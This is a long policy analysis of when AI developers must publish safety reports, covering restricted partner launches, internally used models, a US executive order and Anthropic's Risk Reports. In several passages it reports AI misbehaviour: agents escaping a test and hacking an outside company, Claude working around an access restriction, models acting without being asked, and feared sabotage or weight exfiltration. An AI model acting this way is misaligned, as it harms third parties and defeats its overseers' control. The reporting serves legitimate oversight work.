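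Anthropic's system card for the model, dated 7 April, runs to more than 240 pages. It was the first the company had published for a model without a general commercial release. It covers weapons, hacking, the model's tendency to act against its users' wishes, and political bias, although Anthropic acknowledged that tests of everyday conversation mattered less for a model with so few users. Anthropic was not planning a general release, but it judged that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model.

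Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, had not required it to hold the model back, so it could have lifted the restriction without breaking its own rules. The policy does require Anthropic, when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, to publish an account of how the new model changes the analysis. Anthropic included that account in the card, so it seems to count access for a few partners as a release for this purpose.

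Anthropic may also have published the card partly because of state law. The card includes several items that California's SB 53 requires, such as a way to contact the company. Glasswing partners were using the model to secure real software, which looks more like use than evaluation, so the law probably required a report of some kind, though it did not require 240 pages.

Mythos Preview was never made available to the public. In June, the security expert Alex Stamos told Tech Policy Press that ordinary people had not been given access to Mythos, while Fable had come out. Fable is a public product built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

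### GPT-5.6

OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, publishing a card while only government-approved partners could use the model. It made the model generally available within weeks, with a second card on 9 July.

The second card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), covers Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It said its approach was to start conservatively and improve with what it learned from real use. Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI accepted that they would sometimes obstruct legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

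OpenAI tested its safeguards without relying on its trusted partners to find weaknesses. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for "universal jailbreaks", which are tricks that defeat the safeguards across many requests. It also hired outside testers to attack the model. A developer can do all of this before it has any customers, so the need to test safeguards is a weak argument for a pilot.

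The same card also contains an argument for ending a restricted phase quickly. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks. Broad access would therefore help defenders more than attackers for now, though OpenAI warned that this advantage might shrink as models improve. While only chosen partners have such a model, small hospitals and volunteers who maintain widely used programs go without it. Restricting access therefore harms safety in some ways and helps it in others, and which effect is larger depends on the model.

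### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

Google used its Fairwind Program for two launches in a row. On 30 September 2026 it announced Gemini 4 Argon but temporarily withheld it from the public, AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Approved cybersecurity partners got access first. Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, the date of Kavukcuoglu's announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

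Carbon, a stronger model, followed on 28 October. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Google planned to collect feedback and adjust the model's guardrails before a broad release. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that release on 10 November, with access for the same four groups. Both restricted phases lasted 13 days.

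KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, describes Fairwind as open to governments and national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure such as energy and finance, and large technology platforms. Applicants fill in a form and go through a background check. Only their internal security teams may use the models, and they must use a phishing-resistant login. The conditions also require their activity to be logged and forbid them to pass on their access.

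Google seems to have reported in a different order from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is long and serious, with sections on weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control and outside testing, but it is dated October, so it came out after the first partners had received the model. Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's safety work in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on the day of the wider launch.

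Franzen noted on 28 October that Google had not yet released a technical report for Carbon. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, still had no card for Carbon when its newest entry was dated 5 November, eight days after the first defenders got access. A list from that date can't show what Google published with the wider release.

If Carbon's training passed the threshold in California's SB 53, then on the reading given earlier Google owed a transparency report by 28 October, because a telecommunications company that uses Carbon to repair its own network is a third party using the model. A short report would have been enough, and Google may have published it somewhere other than its list of cards. Google could also argue that defenders had access mainly to evaluate the model, which is more plausible for a 13-day trial than for one with no end date.

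| Model | First outside users | Safety report | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Organisations maintaining important software, April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None for this model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Partners approved by the US government, June 2026 | Preview card in June, full card on 9 July | July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Fairwind partners, 30 September 2026 | Full report in October; card dated 13 October | 13 October 2026 |
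| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected cyber defenders, 28 October 2026 | None on Google's list of cards as of its 5 November entry | 10 November 2026 |

### A stage or a permanent tier

Developers usually defend restricted access as a stage on the way to release, but some restrictions tend to remain after release. OpenAI planned to keep GPT-5.6's most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for trusted defenders after everyone else had the model. Google similarly kept a specialised cybersecurity version of Carbon, with fewer guardrails, in Fairwind after 10 November, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*.

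This weakens any rule that waits for a general release, because the version with the fewest protections may never be generally released. A company could publish a card about the filtered model that subscribers use and say little about the one that 600 security teams use. Google's Argon report has a section on Fairwind, which suggests that Google avoided this to some extent.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a smaller security model tuned from Gemini 3.5 Flash to find and patch weaknesses. It planned to offer the model only to governments and trusted partners, and only through CodeMender, its tool for repairing code. This combines two protections that developers recommend, restricted access to the model and a limited product built around it.

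The list of model cards has no separate entry for Flash Cyber. Google last updated the card for the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, two months before it announced the cyber version. Google may have reported its tests of the cyber version elsewhere, or judged that the older results still applied. Either way, a duty that began with general release would not have required a card for Flash Cyber in July. By the time Google published *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Fairwind partners were already using Flash Cyber's successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber.

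### Executive Order 14409

The US government accepts that restricted access can be valuable, but it wants to see the most capable models before even restricted access begins. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of the order is about defending American computer systems, but Section 3 sets up a voluntary arrangement for "covered frontier models".

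Whether a model is covered depends on its hacking ability alone, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Officials must develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model counts as covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

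The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified US test with the EU's published criteria. A European developer can add up its computing power to see whether it meets the criteria, but Latham & Watkins point out that an American developer has to ask because it cannot see the test.

The order gave officials 60 days to design a framework for developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

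In the second step, the order's wording counts the 30 days back from the date trusted partners first get access to a model. General release may come weeks later or never. The Next Web summarised this step as submitting a model 30 days before release, which is how many people understood it. If the invented company had opened version A to a few chosen partners on 10 February, the government could have had the model from 11 January, the day after staff began to use it. For Mythos Preview, the comparable date would have been in early March.

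The order therefore treats restricted access both as a safeguard for the public and as an event risky enough for the government to want to examine the model first. It also describes restricted access as a release. That undercuts the claim that a limited opening is too small to count, though the order calls for much less than a public report. The government has to protect the developer's confidential information, and the order does not require anyone to publish the results. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could take part by giving access for a few hours.

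Section 3 sets no date for a company to approach the government if it skips the partner stage and sells an agent straight to subscribers. Latham & Watkins note that the order does not define "other trusted partners," so the term might cover a dozen banks or every business customer who signs a contract.

Trump had rejected a stricter version of the order. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft included a mandatory 90-day review before release, and he cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he thought the order could make the United States lose its lead in AI. The final text states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

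### A framework nobody outside can read

The White House says it finished the framework on 1 August 2026, the order's deadline. It had not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

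Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the framework rests on. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, lists the defendants as the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

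Allen objects that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release products and which customers may use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. This overstates the order, which gives officials no power to refuse a release, but it is closer to what happens in practice. The government approved the customers for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, weeks before the framework existed. Allen also argues that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before, and a company that remembers this may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

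TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, an entry in a software directory, reports that Google described Carbon as going through the government's voluntary testing before release. Without the framework, a reader cannot tell what the testing involved or whether Carbon could have failed it.

### Who gets in, and what can go wrong

Secrecy is also a problem with the companies' own programmes. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* observed that Google had published neither its criteria for choosing users nor a date for general release. Google says Fairwind has more than 650 partners and displays some of their logos. This shows that the programme is not tiny, but nobody can judge from it whether the vetting is strict.

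A company has a fair reason not to publish a full list of users with access, since attackers could use it to choose which accounts to steal, but a regulator could hold the names. That reason doesn't justify withholding the criteria for access, the number of users in each sector, or how many applicants the company turned away.

Outsiders also can't check what the company says about the model. Stamos thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and very good at writing working attacks, but he complained that Anthropic had played it up as far beyond every rival. A restricted launch is good publicity, and it makes such a dispute hard to settle because the sceptics don't have the model. Publishing detailed results helps, since other experts can at least examine the tests.

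Vetting reduces but doesn't eliminate the chance that a user means harm. With 650 organisations, even five authorised people at each would make 3,250 accounts, and an attacker needs only one. Google's logging and login rules are sensible responses, but they would be of limited use against an authorised employee who decides to misuse the model, because the log may reveal the damage only afterwards.

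Developers say less about the danger to vetted users. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far, but warned that the model's rare bad actions could be very concerning because it was so capable. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things users had not asked for, though the rate was still low. The first customers for these models run hospitals, banks and power grids, where an agent that deletes the wrong files does more damage than on a student's laptop. The people in a restricted programme may therefore need the safety report more than the public does.

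The usual reply is that these customers have experts, contracts and direct contact with the developer, and can get the test results privately. This is a good reply for a national cyber agency, but less convincing for a regional hospital, which has little power to make demands of the developer and would benefit from independent researchers' analysis of a published report.

Restricted access can also widen or go on for a long time. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its label in 2025 as it went from an experimental launch to hundreds of millions of free users, and deep research ran for 73 days before OpenAI released o3. Google's two 13-day phases show that a preview can be short, but nothing required them to be. A rule could add a time limit, say 60 days, to the vetting test suggested earlier. Argon and Carbon would have stayed within it. Mythos Preview would have exceeded it, but Anthropic would have had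 nothing more to do, because it had already published its card.

### Publishing without releasing

The cases give little reason to fear that a duty to report would stop companies from starting with a limited release. Anthropic and OpenAI both published cards when only selected partners had their models, and both still went ahead with the restricted launch. But these are only two companies, and both have large safety teams. A developer with forty staff might well find a 240-page card too much work and skip the pilot. The obvious remedy is to ask smaller developers for a shorter card, as California already does.

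Mythos Preview is the most useful example because Anthropic separated two decisions that most promises and practices join together. It decided to tell outsiders what the model could do but not to give most of them access. Its reasons for restricting access did not prevent it from publishing that information. If anything, they made the system card more valuable, since software companies needed to know that a model could now break into major browsers on its own and that Anthropic's rivals would probably build similar ones.

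Publishing early reveals to competitors how far ahead a company is, and can reveal to criminals which kinds of attack have become practical. SB 53 allows a developer to leave out trade secrets and working details. Neither concern depends on how many customers the model has, so neither justifies delaying publication until general release in particular.

The safety benefit of restricted access is a good reason to delay a model's general release, but not to delay telling people about the model. A rule could require a company to publish its results when the first outside customer starts using a model for real work, and let the company take as long as it likes to release the model to everyone else. Anthropic would have complied with that rule in April. Google, if its list of model cards was complete, would have had to publish Carbon's results 13 days before the general release.

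## The view that duties should not wait for a release

A rule that starts with the first outside customer still doesn't cover the weeks or months when only the developer's own staff use a model. People who hold the fourth view think the duty to assess a model and report on it should begin during this period or earlier, because staff often use the newest models with the fewest restrictions. They think the duty should apply even if the company never launches anything.

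The view seems right about where much of the danger lies. It is harder to say what event other than a release should start the duty, and who should get the report.

### Danger inside the company

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing a model shortly before launch is not enough to manage the risk. An AI agent that a company uses internally could try to sabotage the company's research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen while the company was still training the model, too early for pre-launch tests to catch it.

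METR pointed out that people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results. It wanted the same requirement for developers of AI that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons. It also objected that companies that keep their models secret until release put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent.

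The comparison supports early security measures, and perhaps inspection, more than early publication, because a laboratory can answer to an inspector without telling the public what it stores.

Kwon and Casper add that companies have less incentive to improve their internal models. When a public product misbehaves, people notice and the company often improves it, as Microsoft did when it limited Bing chat conversations to five turns. People outside the company can't complain about a model they don't know exists. Yet a company's decisions about its internal models help determine what its later public models can do.

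Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* makes a similar argument and describes models used only inside companies as the ones the AI research community understands least. Apollo acknowledges that it, too, has little information about how companies use their models internally. This makes its account of the danger less certain but supports its complaint, since governments know little more.

In early 2025, this view rested mostly on warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Mills (2026) attributes that attack and some of the industry's other most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models in *AI employees sound alarm*. The attack affected an outside company even though the models involved had not been released.

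The incident doesn't perfectly fit the argument about internal use, because the agents were taking part in a test, not doing real work for OpenAI's staff. A rule that took effect when staff began to rely on a model might have failed to cover it, just as a release rule did. The incident better fits METR's wider point that training and testing can be dangerous in themselves.

Unreleased models also do useful work with effects far beyond the company that built them. Mills gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had tried to prove for more than 150 years until a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude.

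### Where else a duty could begin

The nearest alternative to release as a trigger is the start of internal use, which is 10 January for the invented company. This trigger covers sabotage and other risks from staff use, but it requires a definition of "use".

A threshold of computing power is easier to measure, and a developer can often predict when it will reach one. The EU's notification duty uses such a threshold. Anthropic once had a similar trigger in its October 2024 policy, which called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of improvements made after the main training. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing, so doubling both the computation and the efficiency of the method would be a fourfold increase. But a large increase may add little danger, while a small amount of extra training or a new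 tool may add a lot.

A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely. Anthropic, for instance, considers its threshold for the automation of AI research met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of AI's own contribution, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold instead. The reliability of such a threshold depends on the tests and estimates used to apply it.

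Reports can also be due on a regular schedule, as with California's confidential summaries of risk from internal use, which are usually due every three months. A company can't avoid this duty by calling a launch something else, but it may start using a model just after one report and use it for months before the next.

The last option is to put duties on the company instead of the model. The company might have to keep logs of what its models do, limit who can change them, protect staff who report problems and let auditors in. These duties would bind the invented company before version A existed, regardless of how many versions it made or what it called its products. But subscribers to the February agent might still learn nothing about the model inside it.

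### Anthropic's three-to-six-month reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, combines most of these triggers. Under the policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models it has publicly deployed as of a *coverage date*, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic must describe its tests and protections, estimate the remaining risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

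A report must also cover internal models, but only those that Anthropic has determined could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier Risk Report. The risks must concern automated research or "high-stakes misalignment", which roughly means a model sabotaging an organisation that relies on it. Any internal model that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" qualifies automatically.

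Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second does not require a release. If Anthropic determines that an internal model's misalignment or research risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed for such risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

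Suppose the invented company adopts this policy and publishes a Risk Report on 1 February with a coverage date of 2 January. The report can leave out version A, which staff started using on 10 January. The next one may not come until 1 August, 172 days after the agent goes on sale. Whether anyone outside learns about version A sooner depends on the company's own judgement:

| What the company determines about version A | When it must publish an analysis |
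|---|---|
| On 10 January, that its internal risks are significantly greater | By 9 February, the day before the agent goes on sale |
| The same, but on 31 January | By 2 March, 20 days after the agent goes on sale |
| Only that it is significantly more capable, and that selling the agent is a public deployment | On 10 February |
| None of these | In the next Risk Report, by 1 August, if the agent counts as a public deployment |

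The policy sets no deadline for the company to formally determine whether a model's risks are significantly greater, so staff could use the model for months before the 30 days started. Anthropic also doesn't define "publicly deploy", so a company following this policy could argue that it had deployed an agent but not the model inside it.

Some checks limit this discretion. Anthropic must share each unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. About once a year, the company must hire outsiders to check whether it followed its main procedures. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance structure, can request an external review of a Risk Report. Otherwise, Anthropic must get a full external review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out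 so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. People inside Anthropic's governance decide whether both conditions hold.

Outsiders now learn more about Anthropic's internal models, but the company promises less than it used to about what it will do if the findings are bad. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

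### Six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

A hard case for the policy arose immediately. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the same day that version 3.0 of the policy introduced Risk Reports and the 30-day rule. Anthropic published its analysis of the model's risks on 7 April, 42 days later.

*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, asks whether Anthropic's analysis of the model came too late. If Anthropic had determined on the first day that the model met the test for internal models, the analysis would have been due in late March. But version 3.0 applied only to internal models posing "significant risks above and beyond" those of public ones. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. The critique concludes that it is unclear whether a small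 risk that has grown counts as significant.

The critique's stronger complaint is about outside users. By 7 April, many of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had already been using the model for several weeks. If their access was a public deployment, the analysis came late. Anthropic could reply that the public deployment happened only when it admitted more than 40 further organisations. The critique calls that distinction unprincipled, since the earlier partners included Microsoft, Google and other companies that much of the internet depends on.

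This also makes the Mythos Preview card a weaker example of early publication. A rule that applied once an outside customer first used the model for real work would have required the card weeks earlier, unless that first access was mainly for evaluation.

Anthropic revised the rule in May. The current wording makes it clearer that the test is whether the increase in risk is significant, so a risk that is still low could now qualify. Anthropic didn't adopt the critique's two simplest suggestions: counting any deployment outside Anthropic as public, and requiring the determination before staff start using a model. Neither would be much of a burden. The August Risk Report describes a review process that Anthropic already has before internal deployment, and the company could make the determination then.

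### Model 2

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, disclosed Model 2, the heavily used internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release. A rule triggered by release would not have required Anthropic to disclose anything about it. According to Axios, Anthropic described the model as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

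Anthropic also gave test results, which Lü (2026) reports in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. On 449 real problems from Anthropic's own research and development, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. On a more general index of ability, Model 2 led Mythos 5 by only about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error.

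Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, put that 1.5-point lead at about a month of normal progress. He guessed that the lead understated Model 2, which might be specialised for Anthropic's own work. If so, it is the kind of model that matters most to this view, because a model unusually good at AI research can influence every later model yet may never become a product that outsiders would ask about.

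Anthropic was less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. This is a problem for any rule with a capability threshold, because a test on which models get nearly everything right can't show whether the next model is slightly better or far better. Anthropic also raised its estimate of high-stakes misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

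Another disclosure in the same report did not involve a new model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons were off for some users from May 2025 to April 2026. Lü explains that a setting intended only for internal use had switched them off for about 50,000 outside contractors. The setting had also switched off logging, so normal monitoring missed the fault for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

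The fault lay in how the company ran its models, so a system card would be an odd place to report it. This is a good argument for reports on the whole company. The case also suggests a gap in Anthropic's own triggers for internal models, because they leave out chemical and biological risks. Leaving those out is reasonable if "internal" means a few thousand employees, but less so if it can include 50,000 contractors.

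### What outside reviewers could check

METR has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports. Its review of the February report's section on automated research (METR, 2026) has two versions, because METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the original review. If Anthropic did, the review improved the public report, and a company's own card-writing process can't be relied on to produce such improvements.

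METR's reviewers had very different amounts of access for the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but a review is a weak check on a company that can block it.

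METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more information, including extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

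That second finding shows how much can depend on the words "we determine". According to Lü, Anthropic judged that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. Experts with access to much of the same evidence thought the warning line might already have been crossed. On 8 July, a week before the coverage date, Anthropic had also revised its definition of the automated research threshold, clarifying that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. There is a reasonable case for that change, but a company that can redefine a threshold as its models approach it has a great deal of control over its own duties.

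Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a line but seemed harmless, its developer would move the line or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to take precautions with an obviously risky model that technically stayed below the line. The August report still moderately improved his opinion of Anthropic, because the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. He thought the Trust should have requested an external review, and that a month-old coverage date was now "quite a while" ago.

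METR's fuller review took even longer, coming out on 5 November, 83 days after the report and 113 days after the coverage date. Anthropic had launched several new models by then.

After the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed three incidents. Members of Congress complained in a follow-up letter, published by Rep. Casar's office, that Anthropic had not fully explained which models and what period those runs covered, or whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents. A regulator with legal powers could insist that Anthropic answer.

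### Cost and the calendar

The August report was 186 pages long, and not many companies could produce one like it every few months. Even Anthropic finished one round of tests in 2024 three days after its three-month limit, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledged. It then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led its teams to put frequent tests ahead of better ones.

Company-wide reports can also save work. Anthropic may analyse similar models together, and a later system card can refer to that analysis. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, it restated its conclusion that misalignment risk was low "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report" and focused on how the new model differed.

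That launch came 39 days after the Risk Report, so it also shows why a calendar can't be the only trigger. Anthropic published a card for Opus 5.5, but a company that relied on its calendar alone could have left customers waiting until the following February for information about the model.

Incidents can't wait for the next report either. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, was part of an effort to report on its models' behaviour without waiting for the next system card or Risk Report. Among other things, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. The report is a good answer to the objection about gaps between reports, but Anthropic published it voluntarily.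 A rule would need a separate deadline for reporting incidents, as Europe's Code of Practice has.

### Trade secrets and theft

Early public reports reveal internal models to rivals, but the Model 2 disclosure suggests that this drawback is manageable. Anthropic revealed what the model was for, how heavily staff used it and how it scored, without explaining how to build it. Its policy allows it to remove trade secrets and dangerous details from the public version, as long as it acknowledges each redaction.

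Disclosure can help a company. Lü read the August report partly as Anthropic's way of telling investors, ahead of its planned stock market listing, that it was still at the frontier. But disclosure mainly helps leading developers in this way. A developer that had fallen behind, or had found an unexpected new method, would gain less and lose more by revealing an internal model.

The security objection is more serious. Thieves could learn from a report on a powerful unreleased model that there is something new to steal, and a detailed account of the company's monitoring could help them evade that monitoring. Giving early reports only to a regulator reduces this risk, but the regulator's files then become a target too. An early notice could therefore be short. Officials need to know that the model exists, what it is allowed to do and which tests it has had, but they don't need to know where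 the weights are stored.

A confidential notice wouldn't address METR's complaint that the public bears risks it doesn't know about. Periodic public reports would partly address it, and a delay before publication would protect the newest work.

### When internal use begins

Companies train many versions that only a few engineers ever try, so requiring a report on each one would send regulators many reports on models that nobody used again. But if only widespread use counted, a company could give its strongest model to ten researchers, each running hundreds of agents, and report nothing.

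A model's permissions are therefore a better test than its number of users. A rule might treat internal use as beginning when a model can change the company's main code or the data used to train later models, or when it can work for hours without a person approving its actions. Permissions are also easier to audit than intentions, because the company's computers have to record them anyway.

Anthropic's automatic criterion, "large-scale, fully autonomous research", is a test of this kind, but a loose one. Staff used Mythos Preview widely in research and training, often as an autonomous agent, but the LessWrong critique guessed that Anthropic would not count this use as meeting the criterion. A company could perhaps avoid meeting it by having someone approve the agent's plan each morning.

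A trigger based on permissions would still miss accidents like the one in July, when agents in a supposedly closed test did things they weren't permitted to do. Rules on the company would have to cover those accidents, for instance by requiring it to isolate and monitor its tests. No single trigger seems able to cover both a coding agent that staff have used for months and an experiment that goes wrong in an afternoon.

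### Models that may stay inside

In November 2026 it began to look possible that some of the strongest models would never be released. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

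Her sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Still, the companies did not dispute in their replies that these debates were happening. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. METR had made a similar argument almost two years earlier.

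Some people she spoke to saw a middle way, in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Selling products built on unreleased models would then become the normal way to sell frontier AI. A promise to publish safety results when a model is released might never take effect, however many people used the products. European and Californian duties would still apply to many of these products. How much users and everyone else should worry would depend largely on how much of the hidden model's ability the products made available.

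## How much of a model's capability a product passes on

If an agent lets customers use only a small part of what its model can do, a safety check on the agent may be enough. If it gives them nearly all of the model's ability, or adds to it, launching the agent effectively releases the model, and outsiders have as much reason to want the test results as they would if the model were sold under its own name.

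The published tests mostly support the second description for agents that take open-ended requests. Filters can remove one dangerous ability almost completely for ordinary users, but it is less clear how much a determined attacker can recover.

### What a product removes and what it adds

Developers can limit how much of a model's capability reaches customers. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that block a request or hand it to a weaker model, restrict the model's tools, or cap queries and working time. The tool that ran code for deep research had no internet access, so a subscriber couldn't use it to attack a website. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it gave paying ChatGPT users a slider for how much effort goes into each answer, so two people can use the same weights and get answers of different quality.

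Products also add capability. A browser supplies facts that the model never learned, and a code tool does calculations that the model would get wrong unaided. The developer can also let the model work for longer, run several copies together or train it for the task.

Anthropic measured some of these gains in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with web search and code. On BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure information online, one copy of Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and a group of copies scored 93.3%.

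Gains of this size can matter as much as the choice of model, so a regulator who looked only at the weights would miss much of what a product can do. A group of copies of the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.5% on BrowseComp, slightly more than one copy of Mythos 5. With tools, Opus 4.8 scored 57.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, nearly as high as Mythos 5's score without tools.

### Deep research with and without its browser

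OpenAI tested deep research on more than 100 public hacking exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These results are for the version with safety training, which customers used:

| Level of exercise | Solved at least once in 12 tries, no browsing | Solved at least once in 12 tries, with browsing | Average success on one try, with browsing | The same, leaving out tries that found hints or answers online |
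|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| University | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The model's scores on the university exercises with and without browsing were within the margin of error of each other after OpenAI excluded runs in which the model had found crucial steps, or the hidden text itself, in published solutions. There were many such runs, and browsing seemed to help enormously when they were included.

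That correction makes sense for judging whether the model could break into a system nobody has written about, but less so for judging the product. A criminal exploiting a well-known weakness doesn't care whether the agent worked out the method or found it on a blog.

The table also shows why usage limits matter. On professional exercises, the model with browsing succeeded in about three tries out of ten, but with twelve tries at each exercise, it solved 70% of the exercises at least once. Plus subscribers had ten queries a month, too few for twelve tries at a single exercise, while Pro subscribers had 120, enough for twelve tries at each of ten exercises.

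Subscribers could not have reproduced the tests, because OpenAI gave the model a Linux machine with attack tools that the product did not include. In that respect, the scores overstate what the product could do by itself. They may also understate what the model could do, since OpenAI regards all such results as a lower bound that better tools or prompting might raise.

Safety training had uneven effects in biology. OpenAI asked long questions about the five stages of making a biological threat, from the initial idea to releasing it. Without safety training or browsing, the model scored above 20% at every stage, but with safety training it reliably refused and scored 0%. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, safety training only lowered the score from 62% to 55%, both with browsing. The average human score was 40%. These questions resemble ordinary laboratory work, and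 a model that refused them all couldn't help virologists with that work. The product therefore withheld explicit instructions for a weapon but passed on most of the laboratory knowledge.

Browsing made little difference on most of the other tests, so nearly all the ability on them came from the model itself. Browsing added four percentage points on questions about know-how that biologists rarely write down, and three on a published test of hazardous biological knowledge. The model fixed 68% of a set of real software bugs with or without browsing.

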